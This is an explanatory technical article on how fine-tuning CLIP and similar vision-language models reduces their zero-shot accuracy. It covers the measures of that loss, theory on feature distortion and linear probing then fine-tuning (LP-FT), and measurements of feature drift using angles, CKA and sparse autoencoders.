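# Why fine-tuning erodes the zero-shot ability of foundation models, and how constraints on the weights try to preserve it

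## Zero-shot classification with CLIP, and how its loss is measured

A foundation model is a large neural network that one group trains at great expense on broad data and many others then adapt to their own tasks. The standard example for images is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples from the task, because its user can describe the categories in words. This ability is called zero-shot transfer. Its accuracy on a given task is often too low for practical use, so users fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled images from that task. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on the task but usually lowers it elsewhere. Many researchers have tried to limit this drop by restricting how far fine-tuning can move the model's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour)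 from their original values.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured the gains and losses in accuracy from fine-tuning ViT-L/14@336px, the best of the original CLIP models, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%. Average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on five other test sets, which show ImageNet's classes in different ways, for example as sketches, sculptures and paintings, or in unusual scenes. These five sets measure only one of at least four senses of "general ability" used in papers on the subject, and results for the different senses do not always agree.

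### From captions to a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, here a list of several hundred numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales both vectors to length 1, so multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

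Training runs in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. At each step the program compares every image in the batch with every caption, which gives an N × N grid of similarities with the true pairs on the diagonal. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

which is small when the image's own caption scores far above the other 32,767. Each caption has a corresponding loss over the images, and the objective is the average of the two. Minimising it raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word by word. That approach learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that ignored word order, and the contrastive objective was about four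 times more efficient again.

This training uses no list of classes, so the user can supply one afterwards. For each class, the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a {class}" and passes it through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the largest cosine similarity with the image vector. The fraction inside the logarithm above gives the class probabilities when its sum runs over the classes.

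As a toy example with vectors of three numbers, suppose the image encoder maps a photograph of a cat to (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Its similarity with the "cat" prompt in the table is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 0.93, the highest of the three prompts. With a scale factor of 10, the probabilities are 88% for cat, 12% for dog and under 1% for truck. Now suppose that after fine-tuning on satellite pictures, the encoder maps the same photograph to (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

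| Prompt | Text vector | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| a photo of a dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| a photo of a truck | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The answer is now "dog", although the text vectors have not moved and the new training data contained neither cats nor dogs. The shift in this example is large, but a real one need not be. *Don't Stop Learning* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that CLIP was never trained with these classes as labels, so the right class may score only slightly above its rivals, and a small change in the model can reverse the order.

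Zero-shot accuracy also depends on how the prompts are worded. A bare class name can be ambiguous, as with "boxer", which is a dog breed in one dataset but could also mean an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 prompts. These gains are comparable to some of the losses from fine-tuning, so comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning is only fair if the prompts stay the same.

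In older computer vision research, "zero-shot" referred to object categories that a model had never seen. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets from which the model has had no training examples, even if it has seen the same categories elsewhere. CLIP's training images from the internet certainly included cats, for example. Their best model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. It did poorly on satellite images, German traffic signs and counting objects, and fine-tuning has most to offer on tasks like these.

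### What fine-tuning changes

To fine-tune CLIP as a classifier, practitioners attach a classification head to the image encoder. The head is a matrix with one column per class, and the score of a class is the dot product of its column and the image vector. Practitioners commonly initialize the columns with the text vectors of the class prompts, as *Lipsum-FT* (2024) notes, so the classifier gives exactly the zero-shot predictions before the first training step.

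Full fine-tuning trains all the weights of the image encoder along with the head to minimise the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class). Some methods also update the text encoder. A linear probe freezes the image encoder and trains only the head. The image vectors don't change, so replacing the head with text prompts for a different task gives exactly the original accuracy.

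That guarantee comes with lower accuracy on the new task. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, adapted a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes. The linear probe reached 85.1% accuracy. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2%, but the model then kept only 41.2% of its original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday classes. Researchers usually call a model's ability to keep what it could already do stability, and its capacity to learn something new plasticity. The linear probe keeps the encoder perfectly stable but is not very plastic, while full fine-tuning is plastic but much less stable. The constraints on weights that researchers have proposed aim for somewhere between the two.

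### Zero-shot accuracy on other tasks

The most direct test of the loss is to take the fine-tuned image encoder, discard the new head, and classify images from an unrelated dataset with text prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses this test, with class vectors from CLIP's original text encoder. Xia warns that with LoRA, which stores its weight changes separately from the original weights, a carelessly written script will load the unmodified model instead of the fine-tuned one and measure no forgetting.

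Retention is zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning as a percentage of zero-shot accuracy before it. Xia's original model scored 61.33% on CIFAR-100, so its retention of 41.2% after fine-tuning on EuroSAT means an accuracy of about 25%. Retention depends heavily on the test set, so a figure means little unless the test set is named. After the same EuroSAT training, retention was 83.6% on Food-101 (dishes) and 73.7% on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes).

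Ratios also understate the loss on tests with few classes, because random guessing scores higher on them. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 45.27% on EuroSAT for the original ViT-B/32. A model that had lost all its ability and guessed at random among the ten classes would still score about 10%, or 22% of the original accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, random guessing would retain less than 2%.

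This measure matters most to someone who wants to keep using CLIP through text prompts, but it doesn't show why accuracy fell. The image vectors may no longer distinguish cats from dogs, or they may distinguish them as well as before but no longer be aligned with the text vectors, as in the toy example above.

### Linear-probe accuracy on other tasks

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) separates those two cases by training a new linear probe on the other task for both the original and the fine-tuned encoder, then taking the difference in accuracy. If a linear classifier can still tell the classes apart, the encoder has kept the relevant information, even if its outputs no longer align with the text encoder's.

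The losses on this measure look much milder. After full fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT, Mukhoti and colleagues found an average drop of 5.72 percentage points over eight other datasets. In Xia's experiment, training the same architecture on the same task lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 36 points. The two experiments differed in the amount of training data, the settings and the test sets, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the gap fits the idea that much of the zero-shot loss comes from misalignment between images and text, and less from destroyed visual information.

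A linear probe, however, is trained on labelled images from the task being tested, and it uses them to repair the misalignment. A user who has only class names cannot do that, so a good probe result is no evidence that zero-shot classification still works. Radford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy, but they measured it across datasets using the original model. It does not show that the two accuracies fall together after fine-tuning has changed the image encoder but not the text encoder.

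### Unseen classes of the same dataset

Other work measures the loss within a single dataset. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) divided the classes of each of 11 datasets into "base" and "new", trained on 16 images per base class, and tested on both groups. One method they tested, CoOp, keeps both encoders frozen and replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from the training images. It raised average accuracy on base classes from CLIP's 69.34% to 82.69%, but lowered it on new classes from 74.22% to 63.22%.

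So a model can lose generality on this measure even if no weight in either encoder changes. The test detects over-specialisation to a list of classes, such as a prompt that works for "cathedral" but fails on "wind farm". It does not cover other kinds of image, and it is easier than real use because Zhou and colleagues score base and new classes separately. The model never has to choose between a class it trained on and one it did not, which is where a bias towards familiar classes would reduce accuracy most. The comparison slightly disadvantages CoOp, because CLIP's hand-written prompts had been tuned with all the classes in view, including the new ones. Papers often combine the base and new accuracies into their harmonic mean, but here it is nearly the same for both models, at 71.70 for CLIP and 71.66 for CoOp.

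### The same classes under distribution shift

The five test sets in the opening example have the same classes as the fine-tuning task but different kinds of image. They test whether a model that learned to recognise lemons from photographs can also recognise a drawing of one. Accuracy on such sets tends to rise with accuracy on the standard test, which makes raw comparisons misleading. Taori, Dave and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) with two imaginary models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

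Their remedy is effective robustness. They plotted standard against shifted accuracy for 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the points lie close to a line (after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). The line supplies a baseline β: the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a given standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

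If the line predicted 68% for A and 79% for B, then A would have an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −3. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) points out that collecting more training data of the same kind does not raise this number, because it moves a model along the line and not above it. Zero-shot CLIP models are far above the line. But ρ can improve while both accuracies get worse, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that an intervention causes. By that measure, the fine-tuned model of Wortsman and colleagues lost 4.8 points.

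Accuracy on the individual datasets in this average moved in different directions. It rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating the original ImageNet collection process, but fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that an older network had misclassified. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder, ImageNet accuracy rose to 85.2%, but the average on the shifted datasets still fell to 72.6%. Some of the loss on this measure can therefore come from the classifier alone.

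Because the shifted test sets have the same classes as the fine-tuning data, they do not measure performance on other tasks. Whether a dataset counts as "shifted" or "other" depends on the data used for fine-tuning. For example, ImageNet-R is a shifted test set for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, but an unrelated task for one fine-tuned on EuroSAT.

### When the measures disagree

*Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models* (2024) treats distribution shift and the recognition of categories absent from the fine-tuning data as separate problems and tests both. Testing only one can give a false picture. Morelli and colleagues report that fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet barely changed average accuracy on four shifted datasets, which went from 59.5% to 59.1%, but zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets fell from 86.7% to 83.1%. The second drop may understate the loss, because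 two of those four datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues exclude both when they fine-tune on ImageNet because, they argue, ImageNet already contains all the CIFAR classes.

Chopra and colleagues give a clearer example with FLYP ("fine-tune like you pre-train"), which updates both encoders with CLIP's original contrastive loss and uses the class prompts as captions. They fine-tune a ViT-B/32 model on ImageNet, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

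| Model | ImageNet | Three shifted sets | Eight other datasets | Stanford Cars (one of the eight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.35 | 55.58 | 59.31 | 51.47 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86 | 55.98 | 57.21 | 45.44 |
| FLYP | 72.15 | 56.27 | 54.37 | 33.72 |

FLYP does slightly better than plain fine-tuning and the original model on the shifted sets, but it does the worst of the three on the eight other datasets. Its accuracy at telling car models apart falls by about a third.

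## Why training on one task changes behaviour on others

Fine-tuning CLIP on satellite images minimises the loss Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the cross-entropy, and every xᵢ is a satellite image with label yᵢ. Two settings of the weights that classify these images equally well have the same loss, even if one of them can no longer tell a cat from a dog, so training does nothing to prevent that damage.

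Every image passes through the same encoder, so a step that raises the score of "forest" for one satellite picture also changes the output for other pictures. For a small step there is a simple approximation. If the program trains on an input x with learning rate η, the output for another input x′ changes by about

−η · ℓ′ · ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at f(x), and ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. The change is zero only if the two lists of sensitivities are at right angles. This gives the size of the side effect but not whether it does harm. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out a case in which it does.

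### An example with two features

The smallest model with an encoder and a head is f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the encoder and v is the head. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pre-training has produced a perfect encoder, b = (1, 1). The right head is then v = 1, but the head is new and starts at 0.2. Every training input is x = (1, 0), so the squared loss is (vb₁ − 1)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

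dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁, db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v, db₂/dt = 0.

The last rate is zero because x₂ is zero in all the training data. The other two imply that v² and b₁² grow at the same speed, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26. The model's output is now correct on the training input, but on (0, 1), which is not in the training data, its output is vb₂ ≈ 0.79 instead of 1.

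The head had to rise from 0.2 to 1 but stopped below 1, because b₁ grew at the same time, which made up the difference on the training input but left it uncorrected on x₂. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change in some directions and not in others, and the head fits only those that changed.

Fitting the head first avoids the problem. With the encoder frozen, v rises to 1 and both outputs are correct. Full fine-tuning from that point changes nothing, since the loss is already zero.

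Full fine-tuning improved the output on (0, 1) from 0.2 to 0.79, so the harm in this example is only that the output fell short of what the pre-trained features made possible. The head was untrained, so it had no ability to lose. CLIP does have an ability to lose, because it starts with a working head made of text vectors.

### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for f(x) = vᵀBx, where the encoder B is a matrix that turns d inputs into k features. They assume the following:

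- The correct answer has the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, and the pre-trained encoder B₀ lies within a distance ε of B⋆, after the best possible rotation. Both matrices have perpendicular rows of length 1.
- The training inputs span a subspace S with m dimensions, where m is less than d − k. Typical sizes might be d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100.
- The test inputs vary in every direction, including those outside S.
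- No direction that the encoder reads lies entirely inside S.
- Training minimises the squared error by gradient flow, from a head v₀ with random or zero values.

If X is the matrix of training inputs and Y the vector of answers, the gradient of the loss with respect to B is 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX. Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so for any direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs, the features Bu keep their original values during training. Changes to the head and the encoder are also linked, because vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant, as v² − b₁² did above.

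The proof puts these two facts together. Outside S the features are still the original ones, so the model can only be right there if the head comes close to v⋆. A head that starts far from v⋆ cannot get there without large changes to the features inside S, and a correct head on changed features gives wrong answers inside S. At every moment of training, then, the model is wrong somewhere. In full, the error L on the test inputs satisfies

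√L ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

Here w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the correct function, σ_min measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and θ_max is the largest angle between the encoder's directions and the space outside S. The important quantity is φ, which measures how wrong the head is at the start and is defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. If the pre-trained features are poor, ε is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no information.

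Two further results compare full fine-tuning with a linear probe. As ε shrinks to zero, the probe's error on the test inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On new data from the training distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can correct them.

### Linear probing then fine-tuning

A practitioner has little control over the angles or the quality of the encoder, but can easily reduce φ. To do this, Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head with the encoder frozen, then trains all the weights from there. Others had already used it as a rule of thumb. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has zero error even outside the training span if the encoder is perfect. The proof is nearly trivial, since every gradient is zero after the probe and the second stage changes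 nothing. They have no such guarantee for an imperfect encoder, so the evidence for LP-FT is experimental.

The experiments used six datasets for training and ten shifted versions with the same classes for testing. On DomainNet, for example, the models trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The ImageNet runs used CLIP ViT-B/16, and the rest used ResNet-50 encoders with various kinds of pre-training. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

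| Method | Training distribution (mean of 6) | Shifted sets (mean of 10) | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

The cases where full fine-tuning beats the probe also fit the theory. CIFAR-10.1 closely imitates the CIFAR-10 training data, so almost nothing in it lies outside the training span, and full fine-tuning wins by nearly ten points. Full fine-tuning also won when Kumar and colleagues switched to a weaker encoder, scoring 71% on the shifted images of Living-17 against the probe's 66%. Living-17 is a set of 17 animal categories that has black bears in training and polar bears in the shifted test. Early stopping did not close the probe's average lead. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to pick the stopping point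 and the learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%.

Their feature measurements support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the feature vectors by an average of 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted images. The theory predicts this order, which held in nine of ten such comparisons. But the feature vectors of the shifted images moved almost 90% as far as the others, whereas in the linear model those of an input outside the training span do not move at all. The encoder evidently processes real images from two related datasets in much the same way.

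LP-FT moved the features 17 to 19 times less than full fine-tuning did, and the better head may not be the only reason. In the ImageNet runs, Kumar and colleagues searched learning rates ten times lower for the second stage of LP-FT than for full fine-tuning, because their other experiments had suggested that LP-FT works best with small learning rates. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) adds another reason. With the cross-entropy loss, probing makes the head more accurate and also makes its weights much larger. Larger weights turn a small change in the features into a large change in the scores, so the encoder needs to move less to fit the training data.

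### CLIP's text-based head

All these tests keep the classes fixed and use the fine-tuned head. The theory also attributes the loss to a head that starts out wrong, but CLIP's head doesn't have to, because it can be initialised from the text vectors. Wortsman and colleagues initialised it this way, and their fine-tuned model still lost 4.8 points on shifted versions of ImageNet.

A good starting head seems to help. On ImageNet-R, Kumar and colleagues reported 52.4% for full fine-tuning and 70.6% for a linear probe, a gap of 18 points. Wortsman and colleagues reported 79.8% and 85.3%, a gap of under six points. They used a larger CLIP model and different settings, so the starting head can't fully explain the smaller gap.

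The loss persists partly because the text vectors are a good but imperfect head, and the encoder has faults too. Suppose the head in the two-feature example now starts at the correct value, v = 1, and the encoder is weak only on the first feature, with b = (0.5, 1). This model is right on (0, 1) and gives half the correct answer on (1, 0). Full fine-tuning on (1, 0) keeps v² − b₁² at 0.75 and ends with v ≈ 1.20 and b₁ ≈ 0.83. The output on (0, 1), which was exactly right, is now 1.20, so this time fine-tuning has damaged an ability that the original model had.

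LP-FT makes the result worse here. The probe can correct the fault only by doubling the head to v = 2, which also doubles the output on (0, 1). Holding the head at 1 and training only the encoder would have fixed the fault without harming anything else. Which part to train first depends on which part is wrong. Both may be wrong on a task like satellite images, where CLIP starts out weak.

Unlike the setting of the theorem, zero-shot use on another task discards the fine-tuned head, so only changes to the encoder matter. In the first example, fine-tuning changed the encoder from (1, 1) to (1.26, 1). Suppose another task uses the same encoder with its own fixed head of 1. The output on the input (0, 1) is still 1, but the output on (1, 1) rises from 2 to 2.26. In the linear model, fine-tuning therefore damages zero-shot performance only on inputs that share some direction with the training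 data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of training in stages, where later fine-tuning overwrites features that overlap with its data and leaves unchanged those along which its data do not vary.

Mukhoti and colleagues report results that we can check this against. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT in several ways and measured zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy on the eight other datasets. The table gives the changes in percentage points. FLYP-CE is FLYP with the cross-entropy loss instead of the contrastive loss.

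| Method | Zero-shot, mean of 8 | Zero-shot, CIFAR-100 | Zero-shot, RESISC45 | Linear probe, mean of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning from text vectors | −14.9 | −24.6 | −28.4 | −5.7 |
| LP-FT | −10.8 | −17.8 | −16.7 | −3.8 |
| FLYP-CE | −14.5 | −23.7 | −28.6 | −5.4 |
| FLYP | −20.9 | −35.7 | −41.0 | −6.7 |

RESISC45 also consists of aerial and satellite scenes, making it the most similar of the eight datasets to the training data. With the text-based head, its zero-shot accuracy fell the most, by 28.4 points, while its linear-probe accuracy fell by only 2.2. This suggests that the image features became misaligned with the text vectors more than they lost information. CIFAR-100 is harder to explain with the linear account. Its images look nothing like satellite images, yet its accuracy fell nearly as much, so the model must process both kinds of image using many of the same weights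 that fine-tuning changed.

LP-FT lost less than fine-tuning from text vectors, and on the linear-probe measure this was true for all ten fine-tuning tasks that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. But it did not prevent the loss, and it can make text prompts work less well, because in its second stage the encoder adapts to the head that the probe found, which can be quite different from the text vectors. After training on Stanford Cars, the model that started from text vectors had gained 18.2 points of zero-shot accuracy on that dataset. The LP-FT model had lost 5.6, even though a linear probe on its features did slightly better (85.0% against 83.5%).

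FLYP is the best evidence that the head is only part of the explanation, because it has no new head to align and still lost the most. Its captions came only from the ten EuroSAT class names. *StarFT* (2025) raises this concern about contrastive fine-tuning in general, noting that the model can still take any text as input, but training on a few templates doesn't ensure that it will work well with other prompts.

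More detailed captions do not remove the problem either. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports on a CLIP ViT-L/14 model fine-tuned on ShareGPT4V, a collection of images with detailed descriptions. The training used no classification head or list of classes. The model's average score at matching images with captions rose from 63.3 to 76.7, but its average zero-shot classification accuracy fell by nearly 4%, and its accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types was only 25.8%.

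### Theories beyond the linear model

Recent theory has begun to cover more realistic networks. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the network f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢᵀx). The task needs m + 1 features. Pre-training has already found m of them, and the remaining unit starts small and points in a random direction. They analyse fine-tuning in which the output weights aᵢ adapt almost instantly and the hidden weights wᵢ adapt slowly. Each hidden unit then keeps its length and turns at a speed proportional to 1/length², so the small new unit quickly aligns with the missing feature while the old ones barely move.

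They prove that the network can learn the missing feature this way from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, however many features it already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least about m times as many examples. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, perpendicular features, d much larger than m², and a new unit whose initial size approaches zero.

Boursier and Flammarion's results are less favourable to LP-FT than those of Kumar and colleagues. When a feature is missing, the probe compensates by giving the old features the wrong output weights. The second stage has to correct these weights, but it trains all layers at the same rate, so the old features change too. They conclude that LP-FT only delays distortion. In their simulation, with 20 old features and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well in the early epochs but then got worse, and it ended up distorting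 the old features about as much as full fine-tuning. The fast-head scheme caused almost no distortion but needed many more epochs.

On real images the ranking was reversed. Kumar and colleagues trained on Living-17 with a head learning rate ten times the encoder's and scored 80.4% on the shifted images, compared with 77.7% for plain fine-tuning and 82.6% for LP-FT. A factor of ten is far from the limit in the proof, and a good encoder may already have all the features that Living-17 needs.

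The size of the training steps also matters, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues does not cover it because it assumes infinitely small steps. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines a two-layer network in which each input has its own pair of weights. At large learning rates the network forgot many of the features that the new task did not need, while at small ones it fitted the task and stayed closer to the pre-trained features. Wortsman and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP ViT-B/16. Learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted data differed by up to 8 points. Someone who tuned the learning rate on the new task alone would not notice this difference.

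*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies the initial scale of the new head in the same kind of network. It shows that, among all solutions that fit the data, fine-tuning reaches the one that minimises a penalty on each coordinate. The penalty depends on how strongly pre-training used that coordinate and on the scale of the head. If the head starts out very large, its scale outweighs the influence of pre-training, so every coordinate has the same penalty and pre-training has no effect on what the network learns. The paper's formulas give the error on the new task, so they predict whether fine-tuning will reuse old features but not whether the network will still perform old tasks.

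Theoretical analyses often treat the sensitivities ∇f(x) as fixed during fine-tuning, which makes the network linear in its weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests this simplification on models that had learned artificial grammars with four levels of rules. Fine-tuning used only half the rules at each level, and the researchers tracked how often the models still produced text that broke this restriction. At the first level, the full model and its linear version began to drop the excluded rules at about the same time. At the other levels, the linear version began later, so an analysis based on it would predict that forgetting starts later than it does.

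None of these analyses covers a model with separate image and text encoders or predicts zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning. For CLIP, the evidence linking changes in the encoder to lost ability comes from measurements. For example, Xia found that drift in the image features predicts the loss of ability.

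## What changes inside CLIP during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can lower CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by misaligning its image and text vectors or by erasing the differences between classes. A suitable realignment can fix the first problem, but a model that has lost the differences has to learn them again.

### Misaligned and erased features

Suppose all vectors are directions in a plane, with the text vector for "cat" at 20° and "fox" at 50°. The original encoder maps a photograph of a cat to 30°, which is 10° from "cat" and 20° from "fox", so the model answers "cat". Fine-tuning then rotates every image vector by 15° and leaves the text vectors in place. The photograph is now at 45°, only 5° from "fox", so the model answers "fox". The same rotation moves photographs of foxes from, say, 55° to 70°. A new linear probe can still classify both animals correctly by placing its boundary between 45°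 and 70°. If fine-tuning had instead moved the photographs of both animals to 45°, no probe could separate them.

Researchers have several names for this distinction. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) calls a fall in linear-probe accuracy "representation forgetting". *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) contrasts "deep" forgetting in the features with "shallow" forgetting in the classifier on top of them. Its experiments mixed stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. A small store kept the old classes separable, but keeping the classifier aligned with the features took a much larger one. Pre-trained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. The EuroSAT results of Mukhoti and colleagues fit this pattern, since zero-shot accuracy fell much further than linear-probe accuracy.

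Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*, measured the angles directly. They trained a small CLIP model from scratch on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and then on five parts of another captioned set, Flickr30K, one after the other. The share of COCO test images for which the model ranked a correct caption first fell from 14.7% before the Flickr30K training to 6.1% after it. The accuracy of a linear probe for ImageNet classes fell much less, from 30.1% to 28.1%.

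By the end, the vectors of 99.8% of the test images had turned more than 30° from their original direction. The angles between image vectors had changed much less, by 10° or less for 74% of pairs. The vectors had therefore moved largely as a group, as in the example with the cat and the fox.

The text vectors rotated as well, which would do no harm if they rotated together with the image vectors. Ni and colleagues conclude that they did not, because 73% of images but only 24% of captions moved by more than 30° in the first of the five stages. This difference does not prove it, since a single rotation can move vectors by different angles depending on where they lie. They also measured the angle between image and caption in pairs that the model had matched correctly. Over the whole sequence, this angle changed by more than 10° in 34% of the pairs, which is more direct evidence because a shared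 rotation would have left every angle unchanged.

The model in this experiment was far weaker than OpenAI's released CLIP. Ni and colleagues also trained OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on product images and descriptions from online shopping. The image vectors again rotated further than the text vectors, and those of over 70% of test images rotated by more than 30°.

If misalignment were the whole problem, a fixed linear map from the new features back to the old ones would restore the lost accuracy. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tried this with ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier without a text encoder. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks and trained on one after the other. Accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They then fitted the map

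T(h) = Wh + b

by choosing W and b to minimise the squared distance between T(h) and the old features, using training images from the first task. Applied to test images, the map restored most of the lost accuracy but not all of it. In a longer sequence of ten tasks, the map recovered slightly less as training went on. More flexible, nonlinear maps gave no significant improvement. So most of the damage was misalignment, and the remainder was information that a linear classifier could no longer use.

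### Measuring drift with CKA and a sparse autoencoder

A common way to compare the features of two models is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Take n images and let X and Y be the tables of their feature vectors in the original and the fine-tuned model, with one row per image and the average row subtracted. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of images, and so describes which images the model treats as similar. CKA compares this matrix with the corresponding one for the other model:

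CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

The brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. CKA is thus the cosine similarity of the two matrices. If each feature vector were a single number, CKA would equal the squared correlation coefficient. A value of 1 means that the two models arrange the images in the same way, apart from overall scale.

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. On the ImageNet test set, the image vectors of the fine-tuned and original models had a CKA similarity of 0.40.

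They also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable. In their model, one is active on pictures of schooners and another on pirate ships. For an image vector r, the autoencoder computes

s = TopK(W_e r), r̃ = W_d s.

The matrix W_e gives a score for each of 2,048 dictionary features, and TopK keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W_d then turns these 16 numbers into a reconstruction r̃ of the original vector. Morelli and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the original model only, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. They report two quantities:

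- Feature overlap is the number of dictionary features active for an image in both models, divided by the number active overall. After fine-tuning it averaged 0.19.
- Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the image vectors. It rose from 0.22 to 1.28. A value above 1 means that the reconstruction is worse than using the average vector for every image.

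The measurements do not fully support Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts. If "active overall" means active in either model, an overlap of 0.19 means that the models share about five of the 16 features active in each. Also, a feature that is no longer active in the old dictionary is not necessarily lost. The dictionary's directions are fixed, so rotating all the image vectors would reduce the overlap and raise the unexplained variance without destroying any information.

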